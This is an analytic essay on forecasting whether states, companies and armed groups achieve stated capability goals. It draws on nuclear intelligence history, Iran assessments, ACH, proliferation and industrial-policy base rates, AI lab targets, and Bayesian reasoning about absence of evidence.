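American officials then underestimated the Soviet Union. They put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953, but the first test came in August 1949. They believed Soviet industry was too backward and that good science could hardly survive under Stalin. Academic scientists who respected Soviet physics had warned that a test might come sooner, but they had lost influence in Washington, partly because they favoured international control of atomic energy. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell attributes much of the difference between the two cases to access, because the Americans could not enter Soviet laboratories or question Soviet scientists as they had in Germany. Rovner and Nancy Gallagher put more weight on the exclusion of scientists from intelligence work after the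 war.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned in November that the Soviets were ahead. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by saying his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

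American analysts assumed that the Soviet leadership wanted to dominate the world and would want the ability to destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. ICBMs were the obvious means. The opportunity would last only until the United States had missiles of its own, so the analysts expected the Soviets to build as many as they could immediately. In 1958 Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. He recalled in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the CIA and the Air Force expected that year that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959, and thousands later in the decade.

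By the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs ready to fire, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the United States had about forty. The evidence came largely from the first American reconnaissance satellites, which had begun to return photographs in August 1960. Analysts searched the photographs for launch sites along the railways, because missiles of that size were hard to move any other way, and found hardly any. Ellsberg remembered the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate as giving exactly four, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats this. The declassified estimate from that September gave 10 to 25 launchers, which was still somewhat too high but far closer than earlier estimates.

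The Army and the Navy had disagreed with the mistakenly high estimates, but their views were given little weight. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, had the most to gain from a missile gap.

Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets were not set on world conquest, because if they had been, they would not have passed up their only chance of a disarming first strike. That may be right, but we can't tell from a missing programme which premise was wrong. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, so even a government planning an attack had good reason to wait for a better one. Meanwhile, the Soviets built several hundred medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe. They may have had aims as hostile as the Americans feared but a different view of which missile to buy first.

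### A warning about AI races, and the reply

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used both cases in 2022 to warn policy makers about claims of an AI race with China. In both, able and well-meaning experts believed that a dictatorship was ahead of them and helped to build weapons they might otherwise have opposed. Their fears were mistaken, so their work mainly brought those weapons into the world sooner. The Manhattan Project also helped to create a real rival, because Soviet spies stole its secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb faster.

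Something similar could happen with AGI. People who think AGI is dangerous might believe that China is close to building it, then argue for an American crash programme and go to work on it. If China were not racing, the programme would mostly bring the danger nearer. The article also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a state can fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily to match a capability nobody has.

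One reply is that all this is hindsight. Nobody in Washington could have known in 1942 what Speer had told Hitler, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. The article itself says that the scientists were "surely right" to start when they did. Rovner makes the same point about the intelligence effort. Because the Allies were already committed to destroying the German army, searching for a bomb that didn't exist did them little harm, while missing a real one could have been disastrous. He adds that suspicion can do more harm in other cases, and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

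The two cases are also famous because the fears were mistaken, so they don't show how often such fears are mistaken. With the hydrogen bomb, the fear of a Soviet competitor was correct. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one nine months later. Scientists who had opposed the American project had predicted that the gap would be short.

The reply is convincing about 1942. It is weaker about the missile gap, which two of the armed services doubted at the time, and it fails for the years after the evidence came in. Work on the atomic bomb continued at full speed after Strasbourg, and its managers began to justify it by citing a possible Soviet threat. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. The United States likewise kept building ICBMs after 1961, until it had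 more than a thousand. Both programmes had acquired supporters and purposes that no longer depended on the original fear. A crash programme in AI started because of a suspected foreign one is therefore likely to continue even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

### Iran since 2007

The agencies and their critics have mostly agreed that parts of Iran's leadership want at least the option of a bomb, but they have disagreed about whether anyone is working on one.

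In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They defined the programme narrowly, as work on weapon design and secret work on uranium. This excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. The agencies also thought Iran was keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons. Many readers took the estimate to mean that Iran had given up its ambition, but the agencies had not claimed this.

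In 2019 the agencies again told the Senate that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a weapon. Ben Solomon interviewed two critics of this assessment in *Has the US Intelligence Community Misread Iran’s Nuclear Program?* David Albright, a former weapons inspector, accepted that Iran had no structured weapons programme but said the agencies had avoided the more important question of whether it was preserving the means to build a bomb. He relied on an archive Israel had seized from Iran, which showed officials in mid-2003 planning to split the weapons project by moving research that had an innocent explanation into universities and institutes and keeping the rest secret. Emily Landau, an Israeli arms-control specialist, pointed out that Iran could develop better centrifuges and missiles without breaking the nuclear agreement then in force.

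She also accused the agencies of inconsistency. They thought North Korea would keep its weapons despite recent conciliatory steps, but treated Iran's compliance with the agreement as a sign that it had no nuclear ambitions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because North Korea had already tested bombs and the agencies were estimating whether it would give them up, whereas with Iran they were estimating whether it was building any. Albright's archive is stronger evidence, but it shows what Iranian officials intended in 2003. A plan to carry on in secret does not prove that the work was still going on sixteen years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had reported in 2015 that some relevant work continued after 2003 but that it had no credible indications of any after 2009.

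In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, repeated that Iran was not building a weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She also noted that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons openly, which had been taboo for decades. By June, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in bombs. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites over twelve days.

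The attack gave Iran a new motive. Euronews' *Hat Iran den Bau von Atomwaffen genehmigt?* (2025) reported a claim by the Italian institute ISPI, based on sources in Tehran, that Khamenei had approved work on compact warheads in October. ISPI explained that Iran's defences had failed in June, so only a bomb could deter another attack. Neither official intelligence assessments nor IAEA reports confirmed the approval. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* records that in the same month Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani said on Iranian television that he would support building a bomb if he could go back to the 1990s. His remark is unusually direct evidence of an ambition, but it was about what Iran should have done thirty years earlier.

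ISPI infers a hidden programme from an assumed goal, and its premises are open to doubt. Iran's leaders may well have concluded that only a bomb would protect them. But they also had reason to fear that Israel would discover the work and attack again before they could finish, and that fear might have mattered more to them.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei in the first strikes. Time (2026) reported President Trump's claim that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Gabbard stated in her written testimony in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since June 2025. She told senators at the hearing that Iran had "maintained intention" to reconstitute it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Both of her statements could be true, but even a real intention to restore enrichment would not amount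 to a weapons programme, since enrichment also has civilian uses.

In May, Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged* relayed a Reuters report that US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need nine months to a year to make a bomb. Before the 2025 strikes, their estimate was three to six months. These figures are estimates of how long the work would take if Iran tried to make a bomb. Readers can easily mistake them for forecasts that Iran will have one within that time.

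The evidence of ambition grew stronger in July. American officials told The New York Times that the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father and wanted a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile. He had never publicly called for one, and much of the intelligence about his views dated from before the war. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relayed the officials' account, but its headline presented the ambition as a pursuit already under way. The article also cites a report that Iran had moved centrifuges into a fortified site known as Pickaxe Mountain. Iran might have done this to prepare to make a bomb or only to protect the equipment from further air raids, and some American officials believed protection was the aim.

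By November 2026 outsiders could see much less of Iran's nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the 2025 attacks, but Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. The agency could not locate or verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in its records, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported, and so could not rule out that some had gone to military use. It was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Yet Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية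 «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

The case that Iran wants nuclear weapons is stronger than it was in 2007, while the public evidence of an active weapons programme has hardly changed. But inspectors can rule out little at sites they can't enter, so a forecaster should be less confident now that no programme exists than the agencies were in 2019.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed an eight-step method for analysts who settle too early on one explanation. He called it *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) and set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

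1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who disagree.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including evidence one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses and remove any evidence that fits them all, because it can't help to choose between them.
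5. Judge each hypothesis by the evidence against it. The most likely one is usually the one with the least against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour.
6. Check how far the result depends on one or two items, and whether those could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the weaker ones.
8. Name future events that would change the judgement.

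Suppose the president of Velia, an invented state, promises to dominate cyberspace. An assessor who infers a programme directly from a stated goal will conclude that her army is building an AI system for cyberattack. An analyst using Heuer's method would also consider that the army might plan to adapt a model made abroad, or that Velia might have only civilian AI projects.

| Evidence | Army is training its own attack system | Army plans to adapt a foreign model | Only civil AI projects |
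|---|---|---|---|
| President promises to dominate cyberspace | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| State buys 30,000 AI chips | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Twelve leading AI researchers join an army institute | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Power readings suggest that most of the chips are idle | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Army officers ask a foreign company for a copy of its model | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

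The speech is consistent with every hypothesis, so the analyst removes it. That leaves one piece of evidence against adapting a foreign model and two against each of the other hypotheses. This result depends heavily on the power readings, which are misleading if the army runs the chips on its own generators. In that case, the home-grown system also has only one piece of evidence against it. The analyst should therefore check the electricity supply first, and watch for an order for the equipment that joins thousands of chips into a single training cluster.

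The table resembles a set of likelihood ratios but is cruder. It gives every piece of evidence the same weight, even though the officers' request for a foreign model counts only weakly against the hypothesis that the army is training its own system, since such an army might still want a foreign model for comparison. The table also does not account for a base rate.

Experiments on whether ACH helps have been discouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis*, Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave a complex case to professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence. Both groups tended to favour evidence for what they already believed. ACH reduced this bias only among the people without intelligence experience, although Heuer had designed it for intelligence analysts.

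Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method (ACH) or not on a problem whose correct probabilities were known. The analysts who had learned ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

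Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* that analysts using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues who used no particular method. Simple arithmetic helped much more, reducing the average error by 61 per cent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts.

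These results are a good reason not to trust a probability just because it came from an ACH table. But in a laboratory problem with a fixed set of possible answers, the researchers have already done Heuer's first step, listing the hypotheses, and Groves's staff needed that step most. They could explain German silence as secrecy and German publications as deception. If they had written down a second hypothesis, that the Germans had considered a bomb and decided it would take too long, they would have seen that it explained both without any deception.

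## How often stated goals are reached

Even a complete list of hypotheses leaves a forecaster without a number. Much of that number has to come from outside the case, from how often similar actors with similar goals have got what they wanted. To use that evidence, the forecaster can split the question into four:

P(capability by the date) = P(sincere) × P(programme, if sincere) × P(success, if there is a programme) × P(on time, if successful)

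These are the steps from goal to capability, except that succeeding and finishing on time are now separate, because a system that first works in 2032 doesn't count in a forecast for 2028. Suppose a state promises to build an AI system for cyberattacks by the end of 2028, and a forecaster gives the four steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is about 11 per cent.

| Step | Illustrative value | Forecast if this step were certain |
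|---|---|---|
| The state is sincere | 0.8 | 14% |
| It starts a programme | 0.7 | 16% |
| The programme succeeds | 0.4 | 28% |
| It succeeds on time | 0.5 | 22% |

The chance of success matters most in this example because it is the smallest of the four values and so has the most room to rise, although halving any of them would halve the forecast. It is also usually the value forecasters know least about. If it could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the forecast ranges from 3 to 22 per cent, whereas a chance of sincerity anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95 gives a range of only 8 to 13 per cent. Proving that the president meant her promise would therefore raise the forecast by about three points. Proof that she was bluffing would reduce it to zero, but the forecaster already thought that unlikely.

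The forecast also depends on the date. If the forecaster gives the programme until 2035 and raises the chance that it finishes on time to 0.9, the forecast rises to 20 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the state.

Chains like this can also make an event look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later stages should be higher. Similarly, a weapons programme that has produced a working system probably also had good staff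 and plenty of money, which makes it more likely to be on time.

One safeguard is to compare the product with how often the whole sequence has happened before.

### States that wanted nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the best-documented record. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The James Martin Center, which co-published the paper, gives sixteen programmes in its website summary. On either count, about half the countries that explored the idea started a programme, about three-fifths of the programmes produced a weapon, and about a third of the 31 countries ended up with one.

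In the invented example, a sincere state had a 28 per cent chance of starting a programme that eventually succeeded. That is close to the nuclear figure, but exploring an option is a weaker commitment than sincerely promising to use it.

The nuclear figures do not include a deadline for success. After Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto reportedly said that his country would build the bomb even if its people had to "eat grass" (Hansen, 2011, *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*). Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998. A forecast of a test within ten years of Bhutto's remark would have been wrong about the timing, even though he was sincere and the programme eventually succeeded.

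Forecasts based on what countries could do have been much too high. President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Six countries had tested a weapon by the end of 1975, according to the dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, and most experts believe Israel had one as well. More than forty countries have nuclear reactors, and Hansen, a former American intelligence official, thinks many of them could build weapons if they wanted to badly enough. Most have never tried. Kennedy's fear may also have helped keep the number down, since it encouraged American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

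Outsiders can lower the success rate more directly, as when Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had disguised as an ordinary building. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, calls South Africa "really the only hider that got out of the barn". A forecaster who suspects a secret nuclear programme should therefore start with a probability of success well below the three-fifths rate for all programmes.

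This record is only a loose guide to AI. A nuclear programme needs special materials that governments have spent decades trying to control, while an AI programme can use published methods, hired engineers and chips that many countries may legally buy. That suggests a higher success rate for AI. But a country can succeed in building an atomic bomb even if others built one first, whereas a state that wants the world's best cyberattack system has to outdo every rival with the same goal.

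### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In an earlier case of large government ambition in AI, Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project in 1982 to build "fifth generation" computers. These were to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. The ministry set up a new institute in Tokyo, and the big electronics companies lent it engineers.

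Foreign governments and companies took the plan seriously. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. American companies pooled their research in a new consortium, the Pentagon's research agency began a Strategic Computing programme expected to cost about a billion dollars over ten years, and Britain started the Alvey Programme.

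The Japanese project spent roughly 400 million dollars and produced working parallel computers. By then, ordinary machines from American companies had become fast enough that few people wanted specialised ones. The project never achieved the hoped-for abilities to converse and reason. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Foreign observers were right that Japan meant what it said and had organised a real programme with a budget and capable staff. They were wrong about whether it would succeed, and they could not have learned from the plan whether logic programming was the right approach to machine intelligence. The same problem applies to a plan for AGI today. Good funding makes engineers more likely to build what the plan describes, but the planners may have chosen the wrong thing to build.

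### China's industrial targets

China's "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 is more useful for a base rate because it had more than 250 targets with deadlines, across ten sectors. An advisory body published them in a document known as the Green Book, so evaluators could compare results with figures written ten years earlier.

Assessments of China's Made in China 2025 industrial plan differ widely on how many of its goals were met. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) found that China had broadly met its goals in half the sectors. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, rated the sectors on dependence on imports, dependence on foreign firms, technology and global competitiveness, and found only railway equipment and electric power equipment strong on all four. The European Chamber of Commerce in China found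 technological dominance in three sectors, NBC Connecticut reported. Beijing has published no official assessment, but the South China Morning Post calculated that China had achieved 86 per cent of the targets.

| Evaluator | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | Individual targets met | 86% of more than 260 |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Sectors in which China met most key targets | About 5 of 10 |
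| European Chamber of Commerce in China | Sectors in which China dominates technologically | 3 of 10 |
| Boullenois and colleagues | Sectors rated strong on all four measures | 2 of 10 |

A forecaster looking for the rate at which China meets its targets could therefore pick anything from 20 to 86 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about what to count. The commission found that China had hit every key target for electric and other new-energy vehicles early, including annual sales of three million, which it passed in 2021. Boullenois and colleagues, using data up to 2023, rated the same sector "mixed" on all four measures. Even a single study can leave different impressions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which commissioned the study by Boullenois and colleagues, wrote in *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* that outcomes had tracked ambitions "to a striking degree".

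The most relevant targets for forecasting dangerous AI are those for building something difficult that China did not yet have, and the results for these are worse than the totals suggest. Planners projected that Chinese companies would supply half the country's chips by 2020, but they supplied 16.6 per cent. Airlines were due to receive a Chinese 150-seat jet by 2020 but got the first one in 2023. China did better in space, where it landed a rover on Mars and brought back samples from the Moon on schedule, but it finished its space station in 2022, two years late. China did build both the jet and the space station, so whether they count as successes depends on whether the 2020 deadline is part of the test.

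The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks China struggled most in industries that were expensive to enter and where a few foreign companies kept the essential knowledge to themselves. China did better where the technology was new, or where foreign companies shared theirs in return for access to the Chinese market. Frontier AI resembles both kinds of industry. The most advanced chips are hard for China to make or buy, but researchers have published many of the methods for training models, and no company had decades of experience with large language models when China entered the field.

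The 2017 national AI plan is much harder to score. According to the OECD's entry for the *National New Generation AI Plan*, Chinese AI was to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025, on the way to the goal for 2030. DeepSeek's models are reasonable evidence that China met the 2025 goal, but "some fields" is so loose that the goal would have been difficult to miss. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduces the plan as an "aspirational document", which is a good reason not to treat its dates as deadlines.

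China's "AI+" plan of 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI applications by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Neither date has arrived. The results will measure how widely Chinese people and firms use AI, which is only indirectly related to what the most capable Chinese system can do.

### Companies with a date to meet

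Car makers made some of the clearest AI promises whose deadlines have passed. In 2016 Ford promised to have a fully autonomous vehicle in commercial ride-sharing service in 2021. It committed a billion dollars to Argo AI, which was to supply the technology, but closed the company in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, with an employee on board.

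Ford had spent money trying to keep its promise, so insincerity doesn't explain its failure. Waymo showed that the goal was possible when it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Both Ford and Tesla badly underestimated how long the work would take.

A company can also end a programme before its deadline. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible.

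OpenAI's more recent research targets are a better test for forecasts of automated AI research. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI capable of intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Altman called both targets internal goals and warned that OpenAI might fail completely to reach them. A company should achieve what it expects more often than what it only aims for, so it matters which wording a forecaster records.

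In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to company data reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents wrote code and ran experiments but seldom did high-level planning. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

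These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful, because computing power is scarce inside the company and the researchers could have used it for something else. They are weaker evidence that the agents amount to an intern, because an agent-workday measures how much an agent worked, not how well. OpenAI also chose and defined the goal, took the measurements and announced the result. The definition is modest enough that the claim is quite believable, but a forecaster should record the target as met by the company's own account.

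Meeting the September goal for an intern should raise the forecast for an automated researcher by March 2028 a little. Suppose a forecaster gave the automated researcher a 30 per cent chance of arriving on time. Suppose also that a company on course for it would have a 95 per cent chance of announcing an intern by September, and that a company not on course would have a 60 per cent chance, because it judges its own results. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so an announcement would raise the forecast to about 40 per cent. The forecast would rise further if outside researchers had set the tasks and judged the results. However, an intern carries out tasks somebody else has chosen, while an automated researcher would have to choose far more of them itself, and OpenAI's data show the least progress in choosing tasks.

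### Data centres, announced and built

A company's promises about buildings are easier to check than its promises about software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, with photographs of its site in Ajman. In October 2024 Khazna said that a 100-megawatt centre there would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete and moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna's claim about the steel was wrong in its obvious meaning, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

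Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Builders were already clearing the Ajman site in May 2024, so even a forecaster who counted from that month and knew nothing about Khazna would have expected completion between November 2025 and November 2026. That range starts after the first completion date Khazna gave and ends just before the second.

One building can't show how late data centres usually are, and companies sometimes build more than they disclose. Musk's company xAI was seeking permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 show 35. A late data centre mainly lowers the chance that a company will reach its AI capability goal by the stated date. It has much less effect on the chance that the company is sincere, because construction on that scale is itself evidence of sincerity.

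### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

There are few cases to count among armed groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had thousands of followers, trained scientists and a lot of money. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks killed nobody. Its nerve agent killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least thirteen on the Tokyo underground in 1995, a small fraction of the number its leader intended to kill.

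Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Al-Qaeda started a small biological weapons project in Afghanistan, but the American invasion of 2001 broke it up before it had produced a usable weapon. Al-Qaeda also wanted nuclear weapons. Hansen wrote in 2011 that intelligence agencies knew this but had not detected a programme, and that the same had once been true of South Africa. South Africa went on to build a small nuclear arsenal, while al-Qaeda never got a bomb, so a known ambition with no detected programme can be followed by either success or failure.

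Both groups were sincere and organised programmes to make biological weapons, but neither succeeded. Two failures are weak evidence about the success rate, because even if each attempt had a 78 per cent chance of success, both would fail about one time in twenty. The stronger reason for a low estimate is that Aum failed despite having more money and expertise than nearly any other armed group.

AI could change that by supplying some of the missing expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without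 it.

Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI makes no difference, but it is better evidence that novices usually fail, since even tripling the 6.6 per cent rate would give only about 20 per cent.

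The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared. Developers' later findings are more worrying, but they concern different people. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding about well-resourced attackers is more relevant to a group like Aum, which resembled them much more than it resembled the trial's novices. But it is a developer's judgement about its own model and can't be converted into a success rate.

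If AI raised such a group's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, the forecast for that group would double, provided the group could bypass the safeguards or find an equally capable model without any. AI may also lead more groups to try. Doubling the number of groups from five to ten would, on average, add as many successes as doubling each group's chance from 5 to 10 per cent. The trial could not measure whether AI leads more groups to try, because the researchers had recruited everyone in it.

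### Which goals enter the record

All these rates depend on which goals somebody recorded. Bleek could count only the countries whose interest in nuclear weapons had left some evidence. The 31 certainly include any country that tested a bomb, but may omit governments that considered one briefly and in secret. The true share of countries that explored nuclear weapons and went on to acquire them is therefore probably lower than a third.

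Announcements are also selective because an actor that dislikes failing in public will announce what it already expects to achieve. Some of the Chinese targets were very safe. The Green Book set a target for Chinese companies to hold more than 80 per cent of the domestic market for renewable energy equipment by 2025, but in wind power they already held over 95 per cent in 2015. China's shipyards were already delivering 36 per cent of the world's tonnage that year, up from 5 per cent in 1999. OpenAI may likewise have chosen its September 2026 date after seeing results that outsiders could not. If so, the announced date deserves more trust than an outsider's guess about the same technology, but meeting it is weaker evidence that the company can do something harder.

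Politics can also push targets up. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks planners probably raised some of the Chinese targets to fit a national demand for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials.

Suppose actors announce 100 goals, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. They reach 80 per cent of the easy goals and 15 per cent of the hard ones, or 54 in total. If people remember every success but forget half of the 46 failures, the success rate appears to be 70 per cent. A forecaster who applies that figure to a hard goal such as AGI will overestimate its chances almost fivefold. The best protection is to use a list of goals fixed before the results were known, like the Green Book, and to calculate a separate rate for the hard goals on it.

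An actor may also stop mentioning a goal without giving it up. The Chinese government stopped using the name "Made in China 2025" in public in 2018, after criticism from the United States and other governments. Boullenois and colleagues found that support for the plan continued under other names, and that tax benefits for innovation grew by almost 29 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022.

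## What the absence of evidence shows

A government may stay silent about a plan it is still carrying out, but forecasters of secret AI programmes more often have to interpret a search that found nothing. Depending on the search, that result can be strong evidence that there is no programme or almost no evidence at all.

### The rule for silence

Let *d* be the detection probability of a search, and let *f* be its false alarm rate, the chance that it would turn up an apparent trace where there is no programme. If there is a programme, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. If there isn't one, it finds nothing with probability 1 − f. Dividing these gives the likelihood ratio for silence, so:

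odds of a programme after the search = prior odds × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

Suppose that thirty of a hundred states have a secret programme and, for now, that there are no false alarms. A search with a d of 0.8 finds 24 of the programmes and misses six. It also finds nothing in the seventy states without a programme. Six of the 76 states where it finds nothing therefore have a programme, so the probability for any one of them has fallen from 30 to about 8 per cent. If d is only 0.2, the search misses 24 programmes, and the probability is 24 in 94, or about 26 per cent. If d is zero, the search finds nothing in any state, and the probability stays at 30 per cent.

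d is also zero when nobody has looked. A forecaster can therefore learn little from the statement "There is no evidence of a programme" without knowing who searched, where and with what equipment.

False alarms make a negative result a little less reassuring, because a search that often raises them returns fewer negative results when there is nothing to find. The table shows how a negative result changes a prior of 30 per cent.

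| Detection probability | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8 | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| d = 0.2 | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| d = 0 | 30% | 32% | 38% |

Silence raises the probability of a programme above 30 per cent only where f exceeds d, meaning that a state without a programme is more likely to set off an alarm than a state with one. That is unusual, because a state with a secret programme normally has the same boastful officials, military building sites and ordinary data centres that cause false alarms in any other state. For f to exceed d, the programme has to suppress activity that outsiders would otherwise have seen.

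An absence of evidence can sometimes be evidence itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals and noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The missing papers were good evidence because physicists with nothing to hide would have kept publishing. But Flyorov could draw this conclusion only because he knew the journals had carried such papers before. An assessor who doesn't know the normal level of activity can't tell that it has dropped.

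### Counting an ambition twice

Suppose that one in eight comparable states has a secret programme and that a leader's announced ambition triples the odds, from 1:7 to 3:7. This gives the 30 per cent probability used above. If a search with a d of 0.8 then finds nothing, the probability should fall to 8 per cent. But the assessor objects that a leader this determined would have hidden the programme perfectly, so he sets d to zero and stays at 30 per cent.

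The assessor has used the ambition twice, once to argue that the programme is likely and once to explain the lack of any trace of it. The second use can be legitimate, because a determined leader may well try harder to hide. If there were reason to think that concealment had cut the chance of detection, d, from 0.8 to 0.5, a search that found nothing would leave the probability of a programme at about 18 per cent. The assessor's mistake is to assume, without evidence, that a leader who wants to hide the programme can hide it perfectly. Determination can also make a programme harder to hide, since a leader in a hurry may build on a larger scale.

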